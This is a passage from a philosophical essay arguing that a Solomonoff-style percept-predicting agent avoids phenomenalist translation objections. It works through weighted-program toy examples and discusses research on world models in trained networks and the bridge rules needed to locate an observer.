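Suppose the first percept is red. That eliminates the top row and leaves three programs with equal weights. The surface is red in two of them, so the probability that it is red is 2/3. The agent then toggles the lamp. If the next percept is white, only the second row remains, so the surface must be white. If the percept is red, the second row is eliminated, so the surface must be red. The agent has determined the colour of the surface by eliminating programs that output the wrong percept, without equating a statement about the surface with a statement about percepts.

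As in the example of the wallpaper under red light, a white surface under a red lamp and a red surface under a white lamp are, for the agent, two programs that predict the same first percept but different second percepts.

A translator could reply that the agent does have a translation. In this small world, the surface is red exactly when the percept would be red at both settings of the lamp. That statement is about possible percepts, and it is true in the same rows of the table as "The surface is red". But the match depends on which programs are in the table. We can work it out from the four hypotheses, and it fails when we add a fifth kind of case.

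### A camera that might be stuck

Suppose the camera may have a fault that makes it always output red. A program that includes the fault needs extra code, say 5 bits, so it has 1/32 of the weight of the same program with a working camera. There are again four starting states. We can give each working-camera program a weight of 32 and each stuck-camera program a weight of 1.

We also need a way to check the camera. Suppose the agent can turn it towards a card that is white in every program and lit by the same lamp, and can look at the card under both lamp settings. A working camera will give white under one setting, while a stuck one will give red under both.

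| Total weight of programs | At the start | After red | After toggling and red again | Card looks white once | Card looks red both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera works, surface red | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | out |
| Camera works, surface white | 64 | 32 | out | out | out |
| Camera stuck, surface red | 2 | 2 | 2 | out | 2 |
| Camera stuck, surface white | 2 | 2 | 2 | out | 2 |
| **Probability that the surface is red** | 50% | 66% | 97% | 100% | 50% |

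The last two columns show alternative results of the same check. Before the check, two red percepts no longer prove that the surface is red, but they make it 97% likely. Toggling the lamp a thousand more times would leave that probability unchanged, because a red surface and a stuck camera both give red every time. If the card looks white once, the camera works and the surface is red. If the card looks red both times, the probability that the surface is red returns to 50%, which is correct because the agent now knows that its camera gave it no evidence about the surface.

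The stuck camera raises the same problem as Chisholm's numb fingers. A translator would have to add the condition that the camera works and then translate that condition too. For the agent, we represent the condition with four more programs. Each program computes the state of the camera as well as those of the surface and the lamp, and none of these three variables has to be defined in terms of percepts. We added the fault by hand, but a full Solomonoff mixture contains programs for every computable fault from the start, so the agent can allow for an exception without first having to think of it.

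The table also shows why the translator's reply fails. Two programs could each model a stuck camera, one with a red surface and the other with a white one. Both output the same percepts whatever the agent does, so no statement about this agent's actual and possible percepts is true in one and false in the other. The agent still distinguishes the programs and gives each a weight. In Bolender's terms, the full set of sensory truths would distinguish them too, because it includes what a repairer would see if they looked at the surface. But the agent has only its own percepts, which are the same in both programs.

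### Endless conditionals

The agent also faces a version of the translator's endless list of conditionals. If it has 20 chances to toggle the lamp or leave it alone, there are 2^20 (about a million) possible sequences of actions, each with its own sequence of percepts. A program of a few lines can generate all of these percept sequences, and the same program works for longer sequences of actions.

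So a program is a rule for continuing the list. It wouldn't have satisfied the phenomenalists, because it keeps track of a surface and a lamp, and they had set out to analyse such things away. The agent's designer has no such aim, so the program can use whatever internal variables make it short.

The possible faults are endless as well. The lens might have a red filter, or a practical joker might be repainting the surface whenever the lamp changes. The agent can draw conclusions without ruling them all out, because it only has to give them weights, and the weights of all the programs add up to no more than 1. At most 100 programs can therefore have a weight of 1% or more, and at most 1,000 can have a weight of 0.1% or more. The sceptical speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue uses this to show that the predictions converge as one takes more programs into account, in any order.

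This also makes it less important whether Ayer's experiences could guarantee that there was a telephone. A percept-predicting agent can agree with Bolender that they couldn't, because its predictions don't require a guarantee. If a world run by Bolender's prophetic voice is computable, it is one of the agent's hypotheses, with a tiny weight that would grow if the voice's predictions kept coming true. Until then, the agent can be almost certain that later percepts will fit there being a telephone.

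### Evidence that bears on whole theories

Quine's holism, the view that statements can be tested against experience only in sets, is a problem for anyone who translates statements one at a time. The agent's hypotheses are whole programs, which it keeps or eliminates as units, so it does not need single statements to have consequences for experience. A statement about the surface gets the weight of the programs in which it is true.

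The original four-state case is a simple example of this. After the first red percept, the probability that the surface is red is 2/3, and so is the probability that the lamp is red. If the agent then learned from another source that the lamp was red, only the second and fourth rows of the table would remain. The probability of a red surface would fall back to 1/2, so the percept would no longer be evidence about the surface. How much a red percept supports a red surface depends on what else is true, as Quine said of evidence in general.

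The agent's version is more definite than Quine's. Holists say that when a prediction fails, one can always save a favourite statement by giving up another, and they tend to leave the choice to good judgement. The agent can compare repairs by how much each one lengthens the program. In the example, blaming the camera adds 5 bits. This measure isn't fully objective, because it depends on the choice of universal machine, but it gives a definite answer once the machine is fixed.

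Holism also explains how evidence can bear on things that nobody will ever perceive. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into the space between galaxy clusters. The expansion of the universe eventually carries it so far away that it can never affect anyone here again. He argues that people should still believe it exists, and that they don't need a separate belief about the photon. They assign probability to the laws of physics, which are supported by a great deal of evidence, and the photon's continued existence follows from those laws.

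A program in which the photon vanishes would need extra code for the exception. If that took 20 bits, the program would have about a millionth of the weight of the one without the exception, although the two would always predict the same percepts. Keeping the photon doesn't lower a program's weight, because Solomonoff's method gives less weight to longer programs, not to programs that describe more things. Yudkowsky points out that a billion extra galaxies wouldn't lower the weight either, as long as the predictions don't depend on exactly where each particle starts.

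A translational phenomenalist would have to find the conditionals that give "The photon still exists" its meaning, but there is nowhere a person could go to have the relevant experience. The agent doesn't have to find these conditionals, because its program can compute a photon without a translation. It remains open whether a photon in the program stands for a photon in the world.

### What would have happened otherwise

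Phenomenalists explained unobserved things in terms of what someone would have experienced. AIXI can answer many such questions directly, because its programs take actions as inputs. Suppose the agent toggled the lamp and the percept changed from red to white. In the four-state case, only one program is left, the one with a white surface and a lamp that started out red. We can run that program again with the other action to find out what the agent would have received if it had left the lamp alone, and it outputs red. If several programs had survived, we would run each one and weight the answers.

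Solomonoff's original predictor has no actions, so it can't predict what would follow a different choice. It could learn from a long recording that percepts tend to change after the sound of a switch, but its programs don't take actions as input.

Running a program on other actions only covers conditionals about what the agent might have done. It doesn't cover "If the surface had been white, the percept would have been white", because no action changes the surface. One could try stopping the program halfway, changing the value that stands for the surface, and letting it run on. A commenter on *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), another of Yudkowsky's essays, proposes this for a whole universe. The commenter would take the shortest program that prints a complete record of the universe, find the place in memory from which it printed a given fact, and see what happens if a stray cosmic ray changes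 the value there.

The commenter then raises a difficulty about records that list events in reverse order. The shortest program for such a record would probably compute the history forwards, store the results, and print them backwards. By that point, changing a fact at the place in memory it was printed from would be too late to affect the rest of that history. We would have to know which part of the memory holds the event and which part holds only a copy, and we can't learn that from the output.

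The agent rarely needs conditionals of this second kind. The phenomenalist needed them because, on that view, an unseen thing consists in them. A program can compute the young Earth, which had no observers, without putting anybody on it. The program does have to include the body, or at least the camera, that receives the agent's present percepts, and picking out that camera takes extra code. This extra code creates a separate problem, but not one about meaning.

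### Does the user need a translation?

The premises have held up so far, but the premise that the agent makes no claim about meaning is true only because the agent doesn't use language. Its builders and users want to say things like "It believes the wall is red", which connects the machine's state to a wall. If they can justify that sentence only by translating "The wall is red" into percepts, Chisholm's argument applies to them.

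Some users do translate, as the speakers in Yudkowsky's dialogue do when they replace a claim about a Canadian invasion with a claim about a headline. Chisholm could object that a censor might suppress the headline even though the invasion was real, just as someone with numb fingers might touch a doorknob without feeling it.

Just before this, the enthusiast gives a reason for tying hypotheses so closely to percepts. Unless theories assign different probabilities to what our eyes receive, no observation could favour one over another, and Galileo's experiments could not have supported his theory. This is a good reason to require every hypothesis to assign a probability to each percept, but not to identify the invasion with the headline. The stuck-camera programs assign a probability to every percept, and in them the colour of the surface is still distinct from the colour of the percept.

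*This Territory Does Not Exist* holds that a belief about what really exists is meaningless unless it affects what one expects to experience, so it translates physical beliefs into expectations about experience. The belief that gravity on Earth is 9.8 metres per second squared becomes an expectation that one's experiences will be consistent with a map on which gravity has that value. This avoids Chisholm's counterexamples, because a map can allow for numb fingers and faulty cameras, but it does so by keeping the physical statement inside its own translation, as part of the map's content. Similarly, a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay explains "Electrons exist" as an expectation that other people will act as they would if their observations matched the commenter's map of how electrons work. This translation still refers to electrons and people. The two translations are reasonable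 accounts of what a belief is good for, but they don't reduce physical statements to sensory ones.

The user can do better by matching a state inside the program with a state of the world. Yudkowsky's *Causal Reference* (2012) describes how this could work. In its example, someone goes outside at different times and finds it either bright and warm or dark and cool. To explain the pattern, they posit a hidden variable called "Sun", which has the value 1 or 0. An outsider looking at this model might ask why "Sun = 1" should correspond to the sun being in the sky, rather than to the sun being hidden or to an anteater in Venezuela.

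Yudkowsky answers by matching the variable to whatever causes the same feeling in the world. The variable causes the feeling of brightness in the model, and the sun causes it in the world. If the sun's being visible has a 95% chance of producing the feeling, then the sun's being visible corresponds to the value of the variable that usually produces it. A translation would have to hold without exception, but this match holds even if a cloudy day or a blindfold occasionally prevents the feeling. The outsider can also use physical words such as "sun" and "eye". Chisholm's argument assumes that the analysis must be purely sensory and must hold whatever else is true, and this matching meets neither condition.

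The surface and the lamp show that percepts alone may not be enough for the match. Suppose we found the four programs without labels, with two variables called x and y. The camera gives red unless both are white, so x and y affect the percept in exactly the same way, and we couldn't tell from the percepts which one is the surface. We can tell from the actions, because toggling changes only one of the two, which must be the lamp. We couldn't do this with a Solomonoff predictor that only watched, because it would have no actions.

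Matching can also fail because the program contains nothing that corresponds to the wall. The full mixture includes a program that always prints red and ignores the agent's actions. It is much shorter than any program with a surface, a lamp and a camera, and if the wall is red and the agent only toggles the lamp, it predicts just as well. Most of the weight may then be on this program. "It believes the wall is red" would be a poor description of such an agent, even though the wall is red and the agent's predictions are perfect. This failure is less likely when the percepts are rich. The shortest program that predicts a webcam's images of a furnished room probably contains something like walls, and a white card in view is enough to rule out the program that always prints red.

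Even then, there may be many programs with different internal layouts. To say that the agent assigns a 97% probability to the wall being red, the user has to decide which state, if any, counts as a red wall in each of the programs with more weight, and then add up the weights. We did this without noticing in the example because we had named the variables ourselves. For a program found by the agent's search, identifying the right state could take a long time, and some cases might have no clear answer.

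The user therefore needs an interpretation of particular programs, which the agent can do without, but not a general translation of physical language into percepts. To interpret a program, the user must already know about walls, lamps and cameras. The translation objections give no reason to think that people lack this knowledge.

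## Whether a prediction program says anything about an unseen world

According to the exemption argument, translation objections don't apply to an agent that predicts its percepts, because its programs translate nothing. A critic can accept this and reply that the agent avoids the objections only by having no views about the world. The phenomenalist's conditionals were statements, which could be true or false. If a program isn't a statement, it can't be right about whether there is a table next door, even though it also can't mistranslate the sentence "There is a table next door".

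### Instructions and assertions

A writer who posts as TAG on the forum LessWrong makes this reply, using a distinction from the philosophy of science. A realist reads a theory as an account of what exists, while an instrumentalist requires only that it predict observations correctly. Two theories can make the same predictions but differ about what exists, so a realist needs another way to choose between them. TAG argues that Solomonoff induction can't provide one, because its hypotheses don't state what exists. They are programs, made up of instructions such as "add 1 to register A", and no instruction states that electrons exist.

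The form of a physics equation doesn't determine what it describes either. F = ma and P = IV have the same mathematical form, and students have to learn from a teacher that one is about force and the other about electrical power. A program is even harder to interpret, since somebody would have to study thousands or millions of instructions just to find out what mathematics it performs. TAG also doubts that a program's weight is a probability. The weights obey the right arithmetic, but the slices of a cake also add up to one cake, and they aren't probabilities.

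Vaniver, another writer on the forum, replies that we should add up the weights of all the programs that implement roughly the same function, rather than look at single programs, and treat the total as the probability that this function underlies reality. Suppose each program combines some physical laws with a random seed that settles the details. If laws of types A and B started out equally likely, and the data has eliminated 99% of the seeds for A and 99.99% of those for B, A is now 100 times as likely as B. Vaniver expects the programs that survive a lot of data to share a deep structure, and would look for their content in that structure.

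TAG replies that completely different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so the surviving programs need not share any structure. A third participant adds that nobody has a general method for deciding when two programs implement "roughly the same" function. A giant program that computed the quantum state of the universe might in some sense contain general relativity, but the theory could still be easier to discover by studying the world than by studying the program.

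The point about missing labels proves less than TAG needs. The English sentence "Electrons exist" is also a string of marks, and it gets its meaning from how people use it and what they connect it to. A program that takes input from a camera and sends output to a motor has connections too. If one of its variables rises whenever somebody hangs a heavier weight on a spring, "electrical power" is a bad name for that variable. But we can use these connections to interpret only variables that make some difference to percepts or actions. TAG's objection is much harder to answer for variables that make no difference, and Solomonoff's mathematics supports the objection in that case.

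### Taking the programs out of the formula

In the early 1970s Leonid Levin gave Solomonoff's idea a rigorous form, which Sterkenburg uses to show that one can rewrite a mixture of programs as a mixture of probability assignments. A universal machine reads a program in two parts. The opening bits, c, name some simpler machine, and the remaining bits, z, are the input on which the universal machine then runs it. The program's length is the sum of the lengths of its two parts, so its weight is a product:

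2^(−ℓ(cz)) = 2^(−ℓ(c)) · 2^(−ℓ(z)).

To get M(x), we add up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with the data x. We can do this one machine at a time. For machine number i, with code c_i, we add up 2^(−ℓ(z)) over every input z that makes the machine print x, ignoring inputs with needless bits at the end. That sum is the probability that machine i would print x if its input came from tosses of a fair coin. Calling it μ_i(x), and writing w_i for the code's weight 2^(−ℓ(c_i)), we get:

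M(x) = Σ w_i · μ_i(x), summed over all machines i.

For example, a machine that simply copies its input gives every string of n bits a probability of 2^−n, so it is the hypothesis that the data comes from a fair coin. A machine that ignores its input and prints 010101… gives a probability of 1 to every beginning of that string. Vaniver's physical laws correspond to the machine, and the random seed to its input. (Some machines stop printing, so their probabilities can leak away as the string grows. Mathematicians then call μ_i a semi-measure, but the argument is the same.)

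Each μ_i contains only probabilities for strings of data. In the toy case from the first section, program B repeats 01, and program E simulates a lamp on a timer and prints the same bits. B has 16 units of weight and E has an eighth of a unit. Both give the same μ, so the formula uses only their total, 16.125. If we moved all of that weight to E, every prediction would stay the same, even though E computes the bulb's temperature and B does not.

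The guarantee on the predictor's performance also ignores it. Since M(x) is a sum of terms that can't be negative, it is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ w_i · μ_i(x), and so −log M(x) ≤ −log μ_i(x) − log w_i.

The left side of the second inequality is the mixture's total loss on the data, and −log μ_i(x) is the loss of hypothesis i. The mixture's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with hypothesis i, is therefore at most −log w_i. With logarithms to base 2, this bound is the program's length, 5 bits for B and 12 for E. But B and E make the same predictions, so they share one μ and we can combine their weights. The bound for both is then about 4.99 bits. The 12 bits used to describe a lamp therefore make no difference to how well the predictor can do against E.

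It doesn't follow that the programs have no content. A person could also be described as a table of probabilities for what they will do after each possible history of sights and sounds. The table would leave out the person's beliefs, but only a strict behaviourist would infer that there were none. We think people have beliefs because of what happens inside them between perceiving and acting. Solomonoff's predictor has no such internal process. It is a function that no computer can compute, and it can be defined equally well as a sum over programs or as a sum over probability assignments.

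### The photon past the horizon

The photon in Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* is a test case for whether weights on programs can be beliefs about unseen things. If the program that deletes the photon is 20 bits longer than the one that keeps it, the program that keeps it gets 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as much weight. But the two programs share a single μ in the rewritten formula, so the predictor would behave exactly the same if we swapped their weights.

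Yudkowsky considers basing the argument on this ratio and decides against it. Saying that the photon continues because continuing is simpler treats the photon as a separate belief with its own prior. People could then argue for all sorts of invisible things by claiming that they are simple. Yudkowsky instead distinguishes the *implied* invisible from the *additional* invisible. The photon's survival is implied because it follows from well-tested laws. Someone who thinks, for no reason, that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way believes in an additional event, which makes their overall belief less probable.

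One commenter on the essay explains the distinction as a two-step procedure. Solomonoff induction first selects general laws without any reference to photons, and a person then uses those laws to reason about photons. This is a good reading, but the predictor itself doesn't take the second step. It only selects programs and reads their output, and it infers nothing about anything else the programs compute.

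Another commenter objects that the program must also include the particles' starting positions, because a friend would need them as well as the laws to reproduce somebody's predictions. This doesn't affect the photon example, because both programs need the same starting positions to simulate the photon's departure.

### The verificationist reply

*This Territory Does Not Exist* rejects the question that the photon case is supposed to answer. It agrees that it would be silly to say the photon disappears, but argues that "The photon really exists" means nothing beyond the photon's place in a map that people use to predict their experiences. The map includes the photon even where the photon is irrelevant to any prediction, but "The map is for making predictions, not for ontology." On this view, people need only say "These equations describe my expectations", and "These equations describe the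 universe" is an extra claim.

The essay also discusses Yudkowsky's example of a chocolate cake that forms in the centre of the Sun and then dissolves. Yudkowsky thinks the claim that this happened is meaningful, because we understand suns, cakes and places, even though nobody could check it. He also thinks it is almost certainly false, because our well-tested beliefs imply that only hydrogen, helium and similar matter was there, though nobody could check that either. The verificationist answers that a different map could leave out the statement about hydrogen and helium and still make all the same predictions, and that asking which map is the real one confuses a map with a territory.

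The author also finds it ironic that Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, which is explicitly a method of prediction. Its predictions are averages over many programs with very different contents, and the author argues that anybody who took those contents as claims about reality would have to believe in an enormous number of things. This last point is mistaken, because weights on rival programs can express uncertainty about which world is the actual one. A detective who is 60% sure that the butler did it and 40% sure that the gardener did doesn't believe in two murderers.

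Program length does not show that realism is the more complicated view. A program that computes the equations and prints percepts has the same length whether its reader takes the equations to describe the universe or only to summarise expectations, because realism doesn't require an extra line declaring everything real. The map with the photon and the map without it do differ in length, but a verificationist can agree to use the shorter one because it is more convenient.

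In the comments, a critic objects that realism explains why science works, since an orderly world produces the data. The author offers a parallel argument that leaves out the world: inductive formulas predict observations well, so induction tends to work. But this restates the success that the realist wanted to explain. They disagree about whether a widespread pattern in experience needs an explanation. The same disagreement underlies Smart's coincidence argument, and Solomonoff's formula is compatible with either answer.

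### When a weight works as a belief

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives a case in which one set of data can't distinguish two laws but another can. An object circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1. The pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance under one law and grows in proportion to the distance under the other. In suitable units, both laws give a pull of 1 at a distance of 1, so they produce the same circle at the same speed, and no one could tell the laws apart from a recording of it, however long or precise. But if the object is released from rest at a distance of 2, its initial acceleration inwards is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the other.

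Suppose an agent has only watched the circle, and its weights favour the inverse-square program by 3 to 1. No percept has yet distinguished the programs, but the weights already guide its predictions and plans. If the agent considers letting the object go, it gives a 75% probability to the gentler acceleration, and it can plan where to catch the object. When it does let go, the result will change the weights. A state that responds to evidence and guides expectation and action meets most of the requirements for a belief. TAG is therefore wrong to deny that any program in such an agent bears on how the world is.

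By contrast, no action would lead to different percepts from the two photon programs, so no evidence will ever move their ratio from its starting value, and neither the predictions nor AIXI's choices depend on it. Yuan and Liu prove, for a broad class of physical laws, that an experimenter can recover the true law to any desired accuracy exactly when some permitted experiment distinguishes every pair of different laws. No experiment distinguishes the two photon programs. The evidence behind the equations supports both equally, so only program length favours the photon.

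So the ratio isn't a belief in the way the 3 to 1 weighting is. A person who accepts the equations does believe in the photon, because people draw conclusions from what they accept and may act on them, for instance when deciding whether to send out colonists who can never report back. An agent built to reason about the contents of its programs could also have such a belief. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, as their formulas define them, never use the ratio.

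### Whose 20 bits?

The number, like the verdict between B and E, depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders of Solomonoff induction often answer that any universal machine can imitate any other with an emulator of fixed length. Suppose two machines can imitate each other with emulators 100 bits long. The length of the shortest program for a given job then differs by at most 100 bits between them. If the shortest program that keeps the photon is 20 bits shorter than the shortest one that deletes it on one machine, it could be anywhere from 220 bits shorter to 180 bits longer on the other, so the bound doesn't settle which program is shorter.

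Sterkenburg's result makes the freedom even clearer. Every Solomonoff predictor is a mixture of all the probability assignments that a computer can approximate from below, and every such mixture with computable, nonzero weights is a Solomonoff predictor for some universal machine. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing the weights. These predictors are reliable in the long run because they give some weight to every such assignment, however the weights are distributed, so the proof of their reliability does not depend on a preference for short programs.

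Another common defence is that predictors built on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulates. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this defence conflicts with the usual answer to the other common objection, that nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictor. That answer is to use computable approximations, but two computable approximations need not come to agree, even on data from a computable source.

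Convergence would not help with the photon even if we had it, because the theorem guarantees agreement only about data. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green if people examine them before a certain date and blue otherwise, differs in this respect. On a machine that treats grue as basic, "All emeralds are grue" is the shorter hypothesis, and the machine's predictor may expect blue emeralds after the date. New observations will soon correct that error, but no observation can correct a predictor whose machine makes the hypothesis that photons are deleted the shorter one.

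One sensible reason to prefer machines on which the photon survives is that a rule that deletes it at the horizon has to mention a particular observer. Observers in different galaxies have different horizons, and physicists have done well with laws that mention no observer. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that the photon would have to know that somebody cares about it. But the theory justifies every universal machine equally, so this reason has to come from outside it, as Sterkenburg points out about all arguments for a natural machine. The belief in the photon and the 20 bits then both reflect a judgement about what good laws look like.

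### What trained networks contain

Unlike the ideal predictor, a neural network trained to predict has internal workings that researchers can examine. They can test whether the network represents the hidden causes of its data or produces the right outputs in some other way.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planetary orbits. They took a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters, and trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each training sequence gave the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. On orbits that it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction captures, and 1 is perfect.)

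Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had an equivalent of Newton's mechanics by training it a little further on new tasks. They reasoned that a network which already worked with forces should learn to predict them from a few examples. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others badly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for formulas that fit its predictions. Newton's law multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance. The search found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

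The test was partly unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does, and the training sequences didn't include masses. So the network may have had no way to learn the planet's mass, which Newton's formula includes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have computed from the positions.

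In the board game Othello, different boards can allow the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The network had kept little beyond what it needed for the next output. Grouping boards by their legal next moves is coarser than the equivalence in Solomonoff's formula, which groups programs together only if they also agree on all later data.

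Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity.

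| Past positions visible | Probe for gravitational force | Probe for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

The network that used two past positions computed something very close to Newton's force. The one that used 100 fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, and its long-range predictions were better. Anyone choosing by predictive score would therefore have picked the network that represented forces less well. Both networks had the same orbits and training goal, so their design determined which description they used, much as the choice of universal machine determines which program is shorter.

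Other networks do recover hidden structure from their training data alone. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden random processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 symbols at each step. The network received only the symbols. It would have needed 242 dimensions of internal activity to track the five processes jointly, but only 10 to track them separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity, and Shai and colleagues could read the state of each process from that activity. Even when they added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks learned to track the processes separately first.

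This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict can learn to separate a stream of data into its sources. It doesn't show that the network represents more than its predictions require. Shai and colleagues compared the network's activity with the information that past data give about each process's future, and in their processes this information corresponds exactly to the probabilities for that process's next output. The result fits both a realist reading, in which the network models five hidden causes, and an instrumentalist one, in which it makes five forecasts.

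A network can also carry information about the world that it doesn't seem to use. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games written as lists of moves. The networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. Balogh and Jelasity then had a program play against each network, choosing the legal moves most likely to draw an illegal reply. The program succeeded against every network. Against one of the most robust, trained on 16 million human games, it forced an illegal move in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

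They also trained linear probes to read the position of the pieces from each network's last layer. If a network used that board to choose its moves, its illegal moves should usually have been legal on the board the probe read. But in one of the attacks on the networks with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves were legal on that board. Changes that would have improved the reading of the board were also almost unrelated to changes that would have improved the choice of move. The probes read only the last layer, so an earlier layer may have used the board before passing it on. Still, the test suggests that a researcher could read the position of the pieces from most of these networks and be wrong to say that the network was using it to choose moves.

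## Perceptual relativity as the problem of locating the observer

A program can simulate a whole physical world and still predict nothing, because the agent scores only the program's output. Suppose a program simulates a room with two webcams, one on a desk and one on a bookshelf. The simulation includes the light that reaches both cameras, but the cameras produce different streams of frames. To match the frames from the desk camera, the program needs extra code that finds that camera in the simulated room, reads the state of its sensor and converts it into a number in the right format.

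That extra code is the bridge rule, which specifies where the agent is and what state it is in. Rob Bensinger, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), argues that an agent needs one because its hypotheses and its data are of different types. A physical hypothesis is about atoms or quantum fields, while the data arrive in the agent's own format, such as a grid of colours. Even if an AI decoded its visual field into 0s and 1s and found the matching transistors under a microscope, it would still have to work out whether a positive voltage stands for a 1 or a 0.

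Perceptual relativity is the fact that how a thing appears depends on the observer's position and condition as well as on the thing. Chisholm's doorknob argument relies on this fact. A program can include whatever facts about the observer it needs, so perceptual relativity makes the agent's hypotheses longer but doesn't refute them. However, some facts about the observer are hard to include no matter how long the program is.

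### Cai's two worlds

Bensinger illustrates bridge rules with an imaginary agent called Cai, which has to predict a sequence of colours. In Cai's hypotheses, the world is a three-by-three grid of tiles, and Cai is the black tile in the centre. Every tile is white, black or grey, and its next state depends only on the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai receives four colours at a time, which come from the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order. The data so far are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta.

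Hypothesis A has a simple bridge rule, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white tile and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the swapping rule. It makes up for the missing laws by adding an exception to the bridge rule, so that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

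We can work both sets of rules forward to check that they fit the data. The bottom row and Cai's own tile stay black throughout, so the table lists only the other five tiles, in the order west, upper left, north, upper right, east. (When a grey tile lies between two white ones, both white tiles turn grey and the grey one turns white, unless one of A's exceptions applies.)

| Step | Percept | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
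|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | white, white, white, white, grey | white, white, white, white, grey |
| 2 | CYYY | white, white, white, grey, white | white, white, white, grey, white |
| 3 | CYCM | white, white, black, white, grey | white, white, grey, white, grey |
| 4 | CYYY | white, white, white, grey, white | white, grey, white, grey, white |
| 5 | not yet seen | white, white, black, white, grey | grey, white, grey, white, grey |

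At step 3, the north tile is black under hypothesis A, but under B it is grey and only looks black, much as a red book looks wrong under Chisholm's blue lamp. A translator who took "The north tile is black" to mean "I see cyan in the north" would have ruled out B without any evidence against it. Cai can keep both hypotheses until the fifth percept, for which A predicts CYCM and B predicts CMCM, and then use the colour in the west to choose between them.

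Until then, the choice depends on how Cai weighs simple physics against a simple bridge rule. Bensinger warns against penalizing complex bridge rules too little or too much. With no penalty, Cai could suppose that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. With too large a penalty, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states, because the simplest bridge rule is that a thing exists exactly when someone experiences it. That conclusion is close to Berkeley's view of apples and tables. An agent could therefore end up with something like phenomenalism because its designer penalized complex bridge rules too heavily.

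Solomonoff induction counts a bit of physics and a bit of bridge rule equally, because only a program's total length matters. But it doesn't require the two to be separate parts of the program. The shortest program might use the same code both to run the physics and to find the camera, in which case its bridge rule would have no clear length.

### The price of a location

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated how many bits it takes to specify an observer's location. Hutter treats a theory as a pair of programs. The first, q, generates a universe as a string of bits. The second, s, reads that string and extracts what a particular observer sees, so it must encode the observer's position, orientation and perceptual abilities. Hutter selects the pair with the smallest total length, ℓ(q) + ℓ(s), among those that reproduce what the observer has seen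 so far.

If we left out ℓ(s), the winning theory would be useless. Suppose we write the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) one after another as a single string, 11011100… Every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite, and a very short program can print it. But nobody can predict anything from this string without knowing where in it we are, and giving our position takes about as many bits as writing out the whole record. Counting the bits needed to locate us stops a hypothesis from winning merely because it contains the truth somewhere.

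The same rule applies to more ordinary theories. The positions of the planets can be read almost directly off a model with the Earth at the centre. A model with the Sun at the centre has simpler orbits, but s needs extra code to work out where the planets appear from a moving Earth. On Hutter's rule, the Sun-centred model is better if the simpler orbits save more bits than the extra code adds.

In a universe like ours, an observer's location takes few bits to specify. Hutter supposes that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed. If we list them by age, the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. Picking a starting time, to one sixtieth of a second in the 14 billion years since the Big Bang, takes about 65 more. By comparison, a single frame from the webcam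 in the first section is about 66 million bits.

Hutter's estimate leaves out the observer's powers of perception. A full bridge rule also has to turn the state of a sensor into pixel values, which may take much more code than specifying the location. Hutter guesses that a program for all known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps 2,000 bytes (16,000 bits) in its most compact form. Nobody has worked out a comparable figure for a camera, so we don't know whether the physics program or the bridge rule is longer.

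Hutter starts from a position close to that of the phenomenalists. The only observation is a string of bits, and Hutter describes everything that people build on it as "imagination". Yet Hutter also assumes that an objective world exists, and suggests that finding a substantial q in the best pair might count as evidence for it. This evidence would be weak, because it would show only that computing a world is an efficient way to predict percepts, which a phenomenalist could accept.

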